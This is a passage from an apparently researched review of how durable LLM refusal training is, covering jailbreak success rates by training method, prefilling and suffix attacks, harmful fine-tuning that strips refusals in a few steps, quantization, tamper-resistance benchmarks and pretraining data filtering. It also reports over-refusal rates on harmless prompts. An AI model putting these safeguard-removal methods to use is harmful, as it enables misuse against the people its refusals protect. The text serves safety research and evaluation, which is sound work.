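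The rest of the training data also affects refusals. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the safety data with general preference data, and every resulting model was less safe than one trained on safety data alone. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to particular examples in general training data. Training on its filtered dataset, SafeTulu, lowered the ASR of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and left their abilities about the same. Removing examples at random did not help Qwen3 1.7B, whose ASR under an optimized-suffix attack was 47.7% with the full dataset and 52.0% after random removal. The number of safety examples is therefore an incomplete measure of how much safety training a model has had, because other examples can weaken their effect.

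### Successive checkpoints of one model

The developers of OLMo publish the model's weights after each stage of post-training. Latif and colleagues used these checkpoints to measure how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models gave harmful final answers. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models reason at length first.

| Checkpoint | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Harmful answers, AILuminate |
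|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of the improvement. DPO then raised the rate of harmful answers in both branches, and later reinforcement learning did not bring either branch down to the fine-tuned Instruct model's rates of 3.0% and 4.8%. More post-training can therefore weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also found that refusals weakened during DPO, in 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same fine-tuning and DPO data. This is likely because most preference pairs, as in the OLMo 3 recipe, reward helpful answers on subjects other than safety.

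Some of the improvement may not come from safety examples. The OLMo developers also released models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. That rate fell to 10.3% in the version trained to follow instructions but rose to 55.7% in the version trained on general tasks.

Both test sets consist largely of plain requests, so these rates show how weak the refusals are but are little evidence of their depth. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) removed the refusal direction from the activations of released OLMo checkpoints. On 60 harmful prompts, this lowered the refusal rate much less for the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint than for the DPO checkpoint or any later one. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim, because the later checkpoints had more training but lost more of their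 refusals. However, a model that refuses less often to begin with has fewer refusals to lose, and the paper points out that the checkpoints differ in data and objectives as well as in the amount of training.

### Three training objectives on the same starting models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with three objectives: plain supervised fine-tuning, reasoning fine-tuning and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Reasoning fine-tuning uses training answers that begin by explaining why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO combines fine-tuning on preferred answers with a penalty that grows as the rejected answer becomes more likely relative to the preferred one.

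They tested each model on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which present harmful requests plainly and in six altered forms. They also measured over-refusal, the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts from XSTest that each model refused.

| Model | Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
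| | Fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning fine-tuning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
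| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Every trained version had a lower ASR than its starting model, which fits the large gap that Biroli found between the barriers of a base model and its instruct version. ORPO gave the lowest ASR in all six comparisons. (A summary in the paper's appendix credits reasoning fine-tuning with the strongest reduction, which contradicts these figures.)

ORPO's training data differed from that of the other objectives, although the paper describes the data as fixed. Both kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts for it. ORPO may therefore have had almost three times as many safety prompts and far fewer harmless ones. Its low ASR could come from more safety data as well as from a better objective.

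Some evidence suggests that the training objective by itself affects how easily a model is jailbroken. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems with several objectives. As training went on, the attack success rate of a role-play jailbreak rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and much more slowly with ORPO. None of this training taught refusals, so ORPO's advantage can't come from extra safety data.

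Lost ability could also explain part of the low ASR. On 200 four-option general-knowledge questions, the Llama version trained with ORPO scored 28.5%, compared with 35.5% for the fine-tuned version and 25% for guessing. A model this weak may fail to give harmful help even when it doesn't refuse. It is also unclear which Qwen model the training started from. The paper mentions switching its thinking mode on and off, which suggests that it was the released chat model and already had safety training.

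### Do different refusal circuits explain different weaknesses?

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for each model's refusal circuit, the parts of the network that cause it to refuse. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the replacement fully reproduced the behaviour on the harmless prompt. A negative score means the component normally makes the model less likely to refuse.

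In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after fine-tuning (−0.33), and an MLP had the largest after reasoning fine-tuning (0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects under all three objectives. In Gemma, fine-tuning and ORPO each produced similar scores across all the components tested.

The models were also vulnerable to different attacks. The fine-tuned Llama model gave harmful answers to 65% of requests framed as role play, while the ORPO version blocked nearly all of them. Qwen resisted role play better but was weaker against encoded requests. These rates are imprecise because there were only 60 prompts per type of attack. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% rate is about 52% to 76%.

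Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma don't support their suggestion that the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models are weak against reframed requests because their refusals depend on attention heads, which respond to particular words. The fine-tuned Gemma model's refusal circuit wasn't concentrated in attention heads, but the model was about as weak against these requests as Llama. The ORPO version had a similarly even circuit and gave no harmful answers.

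Qwen's weakness also predates this training. The starting model answered more than 70% of the requests in each of two encoded forms, and these answers make up well over half of its 140 harmful answers on StrongREJECT. After ORPO, 11 of the 16 remaining harmful answers came from one of these forms. Qwen may be better at reading encoded text, and the new training did not fully extend its refusals to such text.

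One of the tests comes closer to measuring alignment depth. To reduce over-refusal, the researchers pushed the activations of two models away from the refusal direction. With the strongest push, the attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 4.0% for the ORPO version of Gemma and from 31.2% to 39.6% for the fine-tuned Qwen model. The model with the firmer refusals lost fewer of them, as the claim predicts, but the test compares two different models with one run each.

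### Comparing released models by training method

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts varied in whether they included a system message asking for safe behaviour, an instruction to begin the answer with agreement, and an attack. The figures below are for encoded requests with both the system message and the instruction.

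| Model | Training method | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RLHF | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B Anthropic | DPO | 8.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8.3% |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | DPO | 11.7% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | RLHF | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B Constitutional AI | Supervised fine-tuning | 85.2% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% |

Without the instruction about the opening, the ASR fell below 1% for all seven models. Results for the two RLHF models varied less across prompts than those for most of the others, and Machado and colleagues suggest that RLHF may make models less sensitive to such changes. But both are Llama models from Meta, so we can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the developer, the data or the amount of safety training. Llama 2 had a large set of safety examples, whereas the Zephyr models started from fine-tuning on a general chat dataset.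 The training method also doesn't explain the models' ranking, since Vicuna, which had only supervised fine-tuning, did better here than the Llama 2 chat model.

The two Zephyr models make the fairest comparison, because the DPO version is the fine-tuned version after further training. DPO cut the ASR from 96.2% to 11.7% in this test, although it made harmful answers more common in OLMo 3. We therefore can't infer much about a model's safety from the name of its training method unless we know what the preference data rewarded. The judge may also have inflated the 96.2% by counting agreement as success, since a 7-billion-parameter model may open with agreement, as instructed, without having decoded the request.

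*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison and reports success against all 40 open models tested. Some models took more effort to jailbreak than others, so measuring effort can distinguish between models that all reach a final attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

### Chance differences between training runs

Models can have different weaknesses even after identical safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, made by running pretraining three times on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and sampled 20 answers from each of the 150 resulting models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

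For each pair of models, the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt were correlated, with a correction for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 means that the same prompts jailbreak both models.

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The choice of test can change which model looks safer. In a comparison of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67% of cases after a second round of post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data.

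The overall failure rate also varied by chance. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of the average for models pretrained on the same data, so two models with the same expected rate would typically differ by about 5 points. This is far too little to explain the gap between the Zephyr models, but it makes small differences between unrelated models hard to interpret.

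The OLMo checkpoints and the three versions of each model in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* avoid much of this problem because they share a pretraining run. Chance still affects the results, since the order of the post-training examples accounted for 19% of the variation in failure rates between the 1-billion-parameter models. Without repeated training runs, a difference like the one between the two fine-tuned Llama models (47.8% against 45.3%) isn't evidence that one method is better.

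The judge can introduce a larger error than any of this. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but they corrected it to 27.8% after checking the judge's labels. Their main finding doesn't depend on this judge, because human labels on four of the models also showed more agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

### Size, capability and type of attack

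Larger models often refuse more reliably, which can look like a result of better safety training. Latif and colleagues measured harmful final answers from four sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning turned off and on.

| Parameters | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate fell steeply up to 4 billion parameters. Reasoning raised it at every size, although the increase at 8 billion parameters was not statistically significant. The weights, and therefore the safety training, were the same with and without reasoning.

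Whether a larger model is harder to jailbreak depends on the attack. After the baseline training in *Follow the Gradient*, an optimized-suffix attack succeeded 38.0% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B but only 11.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. An attack spread over several conversation turns succeeded at almost the same rate against both, 42.7% for the 1B model and 41.7% for the 8B model. A tester who used only the suffix attack would conclude that the larger model was much safer.

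Greater capability can create weaknesses. *Jailbroken* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave unclear answers to encoded requests, apparently because it could not understand them rather than because it was refusing. A more capable model with the same safety training might have complied. Testers can check for this by encoding harmless requests in the same way. If the model can't answer those either, its low ASR isn't evidence that its refusals are robust.

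The same paper shows that safety training can protect a model against one kind of attack but not others. An early version of Anthropic's Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack in the test. But when the researchers chose the best attack for each request, they succeeded every time.

### Over-refusal and filters

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR counts as good safety training only if the model still answers harmless requests. In the role-play test, Claude also refused a harmless control request. The Gemma model trained with ORPO had an ASR of 0.0% on StrongREJECT but refused 31.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. After reasoning fine-tuning, Gemma had a higher ASR, 7.9%, but refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts. A model that refuses often can still be jailbroken. The fine-tuned Llama model refused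 59.6% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

Companies can also add filters to a deployed model, such as separate classifiers that block harmful requests or answers. Suppose that a random variation of a request gets a harmful answer from the model 10% of the time. A tester needs 7 attempts for an even chance of success. If the company adds a filter that stops 90% of harmful answers, independently on each attempt, the tester needs 69 attempts, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The time experts need to jailbreak a deployed system therefore depends on the model, its filters, the experts' skill and any limits on their accounts. To measure the effect of safety training alone, testers need access to the model without the filters.

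## How long refusals last when the weights are changed

Filters protect a model only while its developer runs it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters or train it further until it stops refusing. For this kind of perturbation, alignment depth is how much the weights can change before the model stops refusing. One can measure that change in training steps, training examples, or the distance between the old and new weights.

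These units don't convert neatly into each other. Each training step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the gradient, computed from a batch of examples, and on a setting called the learning rate. Ten large steps can change a model more than a thousand small ones, so a step count is only useful for comparing models that received the same further training with the same settings.

### Why a few steps can be enough

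Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and tested it on HEx-PHI as training progressed.

| Training steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

With a threshold of 50%, this model's alignment depth under harmful fine-tuning is between two and four steps.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples pushes hardest on the tokens the model gives a low probability. The push on a token, meaning the size of the loss gradient on its logit, is one minus its probability. Suppose the chat model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and a later word a probability of 0.80. The first word has a loss of 4.6 and a push of 0.99, while the later word has a loss of 0.22 and a push of 0.20. If safety training made the opening unlikely but left the later words about as likely as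 in the base model, harmful fine-tuning has little to change except the opening.

Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both the loss and the gradients. After a few steps, the model's predictions had also changed most at the first few tokens. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens, the final attack success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This is stronger evidence than the gradients because it shows that the attack depended on changing the opening.

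Deeper safety training would not necessarily last much longer. If training also made the later words of harmful answers unlikely, harmful fine-tuning would have more to undo, but those words would have large losses, so each step would also change the weights more. Qi and colleagues' model trained on recovery examples withstood prefilling well but was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, although in several cases its ASR afterward was lower than the original model's.

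### Training on harmless data

Refusals can also weaken when nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models on three ordinary tasks. The table includes their harmful fine-tuning for comparison.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
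| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning on summarization data raised Llama 2's attack success rate (ASR) to 23.4% but hardly affected Gemma's. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, however, removed Gemma's refusals almost as thoroughly as Llama 2's, so Gemma's refusals were not durable in general.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the first tokens may matter here too. If every answer in a dataset starts directly with a summary or a query, training may teach the model to skip the point at which it would normally refuse. Training on the database task also probably changed Llama 2 more than Gemma, since Llama 2's score rose from 14.9 to 99.1 while Gemma's rose from 88.0 to 99.2. But Gemma improved more than Llama 2 at mathematics and still kept its refusals, so the amount learned can't be the whole explanation.

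*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) found the same kind of erosion in newer open models, with little loss of ability. Its figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical accident, because they are the most harmful results from a search over many training settings for each model.

### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general explanation, called elasticity. The paper argues that a model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when trained further, because it saw far more data in pretraining than in safety training.

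The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and one with probability 0.125 takes three. This code length is the usual training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm. Training one model on several datasets is therefore like finding one code for all of them, and a code with limited capacity saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset.

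Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data, and D₃ a small set of new data. Ji and colleagues derive that as D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁, by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|, where the bars denote the size of a dataset. If pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and safety training used 100 million, the factor would be about 10,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

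|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂.

Here Δ is the change in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that of the dataset.

However, the theorem doesn't quite describe fine-tuning, because it assumes a model fitted to all three datasets together, where the order of training makes no difference. In such a model, a few harmful examples would have little effect compared with 100 million tokens of safety data. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data, which is probably a large part of why so few examples have such a large effect. The theorem predicts which of the two older datasets loses more, but not how many steps a refusal survives.

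Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and earlier copies on later copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three base models and three datasets. On the safety dataset, the differences for the two Llama 2 models were small, from 0.0007 to 0.014 on losses of about 0.25. Ji and colleagues interpret the lower loss as a pull towards pretraining. But the two directions use different texts, and the earlier copies' answers may be easier to predict. A later copy has also had more training, which could help it fit any answers in the same style.

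More safety training did not make refusals last longer in the second experiment, which tests the question more directly. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe data started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. They call this effect rebound. The higher starting point could explain why these models lost safety faster, but not why they ended up less safe.

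Rebound also fits poorly with Ji and colleagues' theorem. Ten times as much safety data makes |D₁|/|D₂| ten times smaller, so the effect of the safety data should fade more slowly relative to that of the pretraining data. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on 10,000 answers to one kind of prompt learns new answers to such prompts faster, whether they are safe or not. Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

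Ji and colleagues also report that rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pretraining result agrees with the theorem, but it comes from checkpoints of one small model, TinyLlama, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. All the rebound results appear only as plots, and they come from small fine-tuning runs, not from the full post-training of a released model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test elasticity systematically across pretraining and alignment, and that the amount of data needed for it to appear is unknown.

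### Rounding the weights and adding noise

Quantization changes a model's weights without any training. It stores each weight in fewer bits, often to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so if those values are 0.1 apart, quantization rounds a weight of 0.234 to 0.2. This rounding isn't designed to weaken refusals, so quantizing a model tests how well its refusals withstand undirected changes to the weights.

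In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct with rounded weights and with random noise added to all its weights. They then gave the model 100 more steps of safety training and repeated the tests. The ASR below is on HarmBench, and accuracy is the average over 11 tests of general ability, measured before the extra training.

| Disturbance | Accuracy | ASR | ASR after more safety training |
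|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 14.7% |
| Strongest weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 12.0% |

The accuracy column provides a control on harmless behaviour, which many studies of internal disturbances lack. Rounding the weights to four bits nearly doubled the ASR. The share of requests without a harmful answer fell by about 12%, from 89.3% to 79.0%, while accuracy fell by only about 4%. Refusals were therefore somewhat more fragile than other abilities under this change.

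With the strongest noise, the order was reversed, with accuracy falling by about 12% and the share of requests without a harmful answer by about 7%. That share fell by about 17% under a cruder rule that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful. Such a rule can misclassify garbled text as compliance, and the noise had raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 8.3 to 20.8.

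The last column supports the claim that stronger safety training makes refusals harder to break. Rounding the weights added 10.3 percentage points to the ASR before the extra training and only 2.3 afterwards, so the lower starting rate alone doesn't explain the improvement. The extra training helped much less against noise, which added 6.0 points before and 5.3 after. Liu and colleagues also tried a short final stage that evaluates the loss at randomly disturbed weights, and this stage lowered most of the rates a little further.

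Both sides of this comparison use the same model, so differences in pretraining or size can't explain the result. But none of these changes brought the ASR near 50%, so the experiment measures how much harm a given change causes, not how large a change the refusals survive.

### Defences that fail under stronger tests

A tamper-resistant model keeps its safeguards when someone deliberately changes its weights or activations. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train such models and often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, tests by other teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps.

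To compare models and defences under the same conditions, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including harmful and harmless fine-tuning. For each combination, they looked for the most harmful result that didn't lower the model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. They rated answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which considers whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Greater size did not protect Qwen3 32B or Llama 3 70B Instruct, which reached 0.88 and 0.93 in preliminary tests.

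If post-training left lasting protection, post-trained models should have had lower StrongREJECT scores than their base models after the same tampering. The Qwen3 models scored only slightly lower. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.76 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the instruct models scored slightly higher than the base models. Their refusal rates were similar, but the instruct models gave better answers to harmful requests. The score depends on both a model's willingness to answer and its ability to answer well, and the Qwen3 difference came partly from poorer answers by the post-trained models.

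Seven defences did little to change this. Most left the average score under malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. A defence called TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct but had no effect on two other models. A previously released version of Llama 3 trained with TAR had lost much of its general ability, scoring about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the original.

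These tests measure the most damage an attacker can do, not the smallest change needed to do it, so two models that fail after 5 and 500 steps could receive the same score. In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues made a model's refusals last longer, but not long enough to withstand a full-strength attack. They tuned the settings of a defence called Booster against a much weaker form of harmful fine-tuning. This lowered Qwen3 8B's score under the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the full-strength attack the model scored at least 0.82 with both the default and the tuned settings.

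### Knowledge the model never learned

Refusal training changes whether a model uses its dangerous knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in the network. A little fine-tuning can undo refusals for many requests at once, and the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer them. If developers remove the dangerous material before pretraining, an attacker has to train the model on the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They measured the models' knowledge with questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

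The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the same study withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful examples. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far.

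In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether developers could go further and suppress a subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of text from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

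| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

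With suppression, the smallest model needed 3 times as much fine-tuning and the largest needed 20 times as much, while general predictions changed little. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, helped much less in both models. The timing of the intervention therefore made a large difference, as it did in the comparison between filtering and circuit breaking.

Document filtering looks far weaker here, where 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it, than in *Deep Ignorance*, where hundreds of millions were not. The studies differ in subject, model size and filter, and in what they count as recovery. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on their style, which a model can learn quickly without learning much medicine. After a longer fine-tuning run, suppression still had an advantage over document filtering on medical questions, but no longer over token filtering.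 The twentyfold increase therefore measures how quickly a model learns to predict medical text, and may overstate how well medical knowledge is protected.

Filtering knowledge out of the training data also protects against fewer kinds of harm than refusals do. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing material when the prompt included the relevant text. Circuit breaking prevented much of this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Filtering is also hard to apply to harms that need no specialist knowledge. Writing a fraudulent email takes the same skills as writing a persuasive business email, and developers can't filter out persuasive writing without damaging the model. Even for specialist subjects, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management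 Framework* (2026) points out that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raises a different objection in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times. He argues that a model without knowledge of dangerous subjects may be naive and fail to notice when someone is using it for harm. Such a model might need less refusal training for some requests but be worse at recognizing that others are harmful.

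### Who can change the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them, and nobody can recall the copies. In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice ran tests in which they removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Peak, a business newsletter, noted that a Microsoft study had similar findings earlier that year.

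Even a large gain in durability may not prevent misuse of open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step tests took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is within reach of many organizations and some individuals. Only one person has to succeed, because others can then download the altered model. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Developers of open models therefore need to ask what a model could do without its refusals, and whether it should learn the most dangerous material.

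Refusals may be harder to remove from the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cautions that removing them from frontier models may not work and can make the models perform worse. Hossain and colleagues tested models only up to 70 billion parameters, so their results neither confirm nor rule this out.

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service have more options because they run the training themselves. They can screen customers' data, add safety examples, limit how far the weights move, and refuse to release a model that fails a safety test. Hossain and colleagues cite work in which harmful training data passed moderation, so screening can't catch everything. Harmless fine-tuning can also erode refusals, and a customer with good intentions may never check for this. A provider that measures alignment depth in training steps can decide how much training to allow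 before testing the model again, if it measures depth with the same kind of data and settings as the customer's fine-tuning.

If users can't access the weights, refusals mainly need to survive the developer's own changes. Later training for helpfulness or reasoning can weaken refusals, as seen in the OLMo 3 checkpoints, and so can rounding the weights to make a model cheaper to run. A developer who tests only the full-precision model may miss harmful answers that the rounded version gives to customers. If the weights were stolen, whoever had them could change them, as anyone can with an open model.

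Control over access also makes filtering more flexible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping one filtered model and letting trusted users connect it to a database of the removed material. A filtered model's ability to use text it is given is a weakness when the weights are open, but a company that controls the database can decide who benefits from that ability.

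## Training methods that make refusals deeper

Methods that deepen refusals can defend a model and also test whether shallow training by itself makes refusals fragile. Researchers can deepen one model's refusals and check whether they survive more disturbance. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of shallow training, because the models differ in too many other ways.

A low attack success rate (ASR) after such training can be misleading. The attacks used in the test may be older than the method, and an attacker who knew about the method might do much better. The model may also have become more cautious in general and started to refuse harmless requests.

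### Recovery examples

A recovery example is a training example in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues made theirs from 256 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Each time they used an example, they drew a random length k, placed the first k tokens of h at the start of the answer, and trained the model to continue with r. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss was

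0.2 · average of [ −ln π(r | x, h_≤k) ] + 0.8 · average of [ −ln π(y′ | x′) ].

Here h_≤k is the harmful opening, x′ is an ordinary request, and y′ is the model's answer to it before this training. The first term covers only the words of the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests the same.

The examples read strangely because the refusal starts wherever the preceding text was cut off. Qi and colleagues further trained the finished Llama 2 chat model on them because Meta's safety data aren't public.

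| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. But none of these tests is designed to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model may now refuse more of them.

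### Varying the depth of the training

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues vary the maximum length of the harmful openings in training and keep the 256 requests and their refusals the same. The last column below gives the number of prefilled tokens at which the ASR first passes 10%.

| Longest opening in training | ASR, 5 tokens | ASR, 20 tokens | ASR, 40 tokens | ASR, 160 tokens | Depth at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
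| No recovery examples | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | Below 5 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 10 to 20 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 20 to 40 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% | 40 to 80 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | Above 160 |

This is strong evidence that deeper training causes deeper refusals. The four trained versions differ only in where their refusals appear, and alignment depth under prefilling rises with each step. Without prefilled tokens, all five models had an ASR of 0%, so they would have appeared equally safe in a test on plain requests.

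The models also learned to refuse at positions they hadn't been trained on. The version trained on openings of up to 25 tokens had less than half the original model's ASR after 160 tokens. The test also used new requests and new harmful text. A jailbroken Llama 2 wrote the openings for training, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote those for the test.

A small share of recovery examples was enough to get most of the benefit. When a quarter of the safety examples had a harmful opening, the ASR after 40 tokens was 6.4% and the win rate was 51.2%. When all of them did, the ASR was 2.4% and the win rate was 48.7%.

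### Do deeper refusals withstand other disturbances?

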